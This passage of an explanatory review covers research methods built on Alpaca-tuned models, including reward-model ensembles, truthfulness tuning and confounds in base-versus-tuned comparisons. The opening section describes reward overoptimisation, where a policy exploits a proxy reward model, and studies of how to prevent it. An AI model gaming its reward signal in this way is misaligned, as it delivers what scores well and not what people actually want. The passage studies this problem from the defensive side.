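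The model writing the answers had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm stood in for the true preferences. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training preferences. They then compared single reward models with groups of five, combined either by taking the lowest of the five scores or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

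reward = mean − λ · variance

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. When the model chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, both rules prevented overoptimisation. Using a group improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with mislabelled ones. With PPO, the two rules needed a small extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

All the models had the same initial tuning, so the tuning can't explain why groups of reward models did better than single ones. But the result may not hold for other starting models. Pythia-1.4B gives poor answers after Alpaca tuning, which may leave more room for improvement than usual. One useful check is to repeat an experiment from a different model, as Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) did in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*. They trained Llama-3-8B to make news articles more engaging without making them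 more polarising, and got consistent results when they repeated the work with Alpaca.

Later studies reused the setup with small changes. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) tuned Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm data but replaced the Alpaca template with OpenAssistant's markers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), overoptimisation began earlier with AlpacaFarm's preferences than with a larger dataset, because the smaller dataset produced a less accurate reward model.

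### Asking Alpaca about facts

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) used Alpaca to test whether models represent truthful writers as a group. If so, training on true answers about one subject should make a model more truthful about others. The researchers tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. For comparison, they tuned other copies on equal numbers of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

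| Further tuning | Judged by a model | Judged by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% |

Practice at answering questions can't explain the rise to 74.4%, since neither ordinary dataset raised the score. A habit of answering "no" might explain part of it, because Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which could be chance.

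Because the experiments start from Alpaca, they also don't establish where the truthful persona came from. It may have formed during LLaMA's pretraining, as Joshi and colleagues propose, or been strengthened by Alpaca tuning, which raises TruthfulQA scores by itself. Joshi and colleagues also found that putting 20 examples in the prompt made Alpaca much more truthful. Trying the same prompt on untuned LLaMA could help distinguish the two explanations.

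Other researchers chose Alpaca mainly for convenience. Wu, Geiger and colleagues wanted to explain a model's behaviour on the price-comparison task, so they needed one that could already do it. They kept the width of the price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) used Alpaca partly because it was easy to tune further, in this case on fictitious texts.

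### What can distort the comparison

When an Alpaca model gives a wrong answer, the mistake may come from LLaMA's pretraining or from the teacher model that wrote the tuning data. This problem applies to *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), which used Alpaca-7B to test knowledge of past events. One check is to tune a second copy of LLaMA on GPT-4's answers to the same instructions. If both copies make the same mistake, it is less likely to come from one teacher.

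Tuning can damage an ability that the experiment is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues tested their own 13B Alpaca on MMLU, where it scored 43.9%, against 40.9% for the official 7B model. That was a reasonable test of whether the tuning had worked, but only a comparison with untuned LLaMA-13B could show whether the tuning had lowered the score.

An untuned control can also rule out tuning as the cause of a problem. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models reproduce 141 differences between groups of people. Two halves of the human data agreed on 95% of the differences, and seven families of tuned models did much worse. The base models reproduced only 53.5% to 69.9%, so tuning had not created the problem.

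The prompt template is harder to control. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that giving every model the same prompt may put tuned models at a disadvantage, so it retested 21 tuned models with questions in their own templates. In the table study, the templates also differed between models, so some of the 11-point gain from Alpaca tuning could be due to a template that suited the untuned model poorly.

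Few-shot prompting tests the base model itself, but it isn't always enough. Llama-3-8B scored close to zero on several of the table datasets despite four worked examples. Better scoring can help in such cases. Munjal and colleagues used a small model to extract the final answer from each base model's output, and they hid the question from the small model so that it couldn't solve the problem itself. When the possible answers are known, researchers can instead compare the probabilities the base model gives them, without having it write anything.

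Finally, chatbot text in the pretraining data can make an untuned model a less reliable control. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent Llama and Mistral base models may have this problem.

### Three versions of one model

A comparison of three versions of the same base model can separate several of these effects.

| Version | Training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
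| Untuned | None | Worked examples |
| Alpaca-tuned | Instructions and answers | With and without the same examples |
| Response-tuned | The same answers, with the instructions left blank | With and without the same examples |

If the untuned version does as well as the Alpaca-tuned one, the ability was present before tuning, and the experiment may not need tuning at all. If the untuned version does better, tuning has probably damaged the ability. If the Alpaca-tuned and response-tuned versions both beat the untuned one by a similar amount, the gain comes from learning what answers look like. If the Alpaca-tuned version also beats the response-tuned one, training on requests paired with their answers matters too.

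Both tuned versions learn from the same answers, so they share the teacher's style and mistakes. To separate those effects, researchers would need another pair of models tuned on a different teacher's answers. Several training runs of each version would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

Gorla and Puduppully's study already includes the first two versions, but not the Alpaca model without examples. A response-tuned Llama-3-8B would show whether the 11-point gain on tables depends on learning to follow instructions, as they suggest, or only on learning to give an answer and stop.
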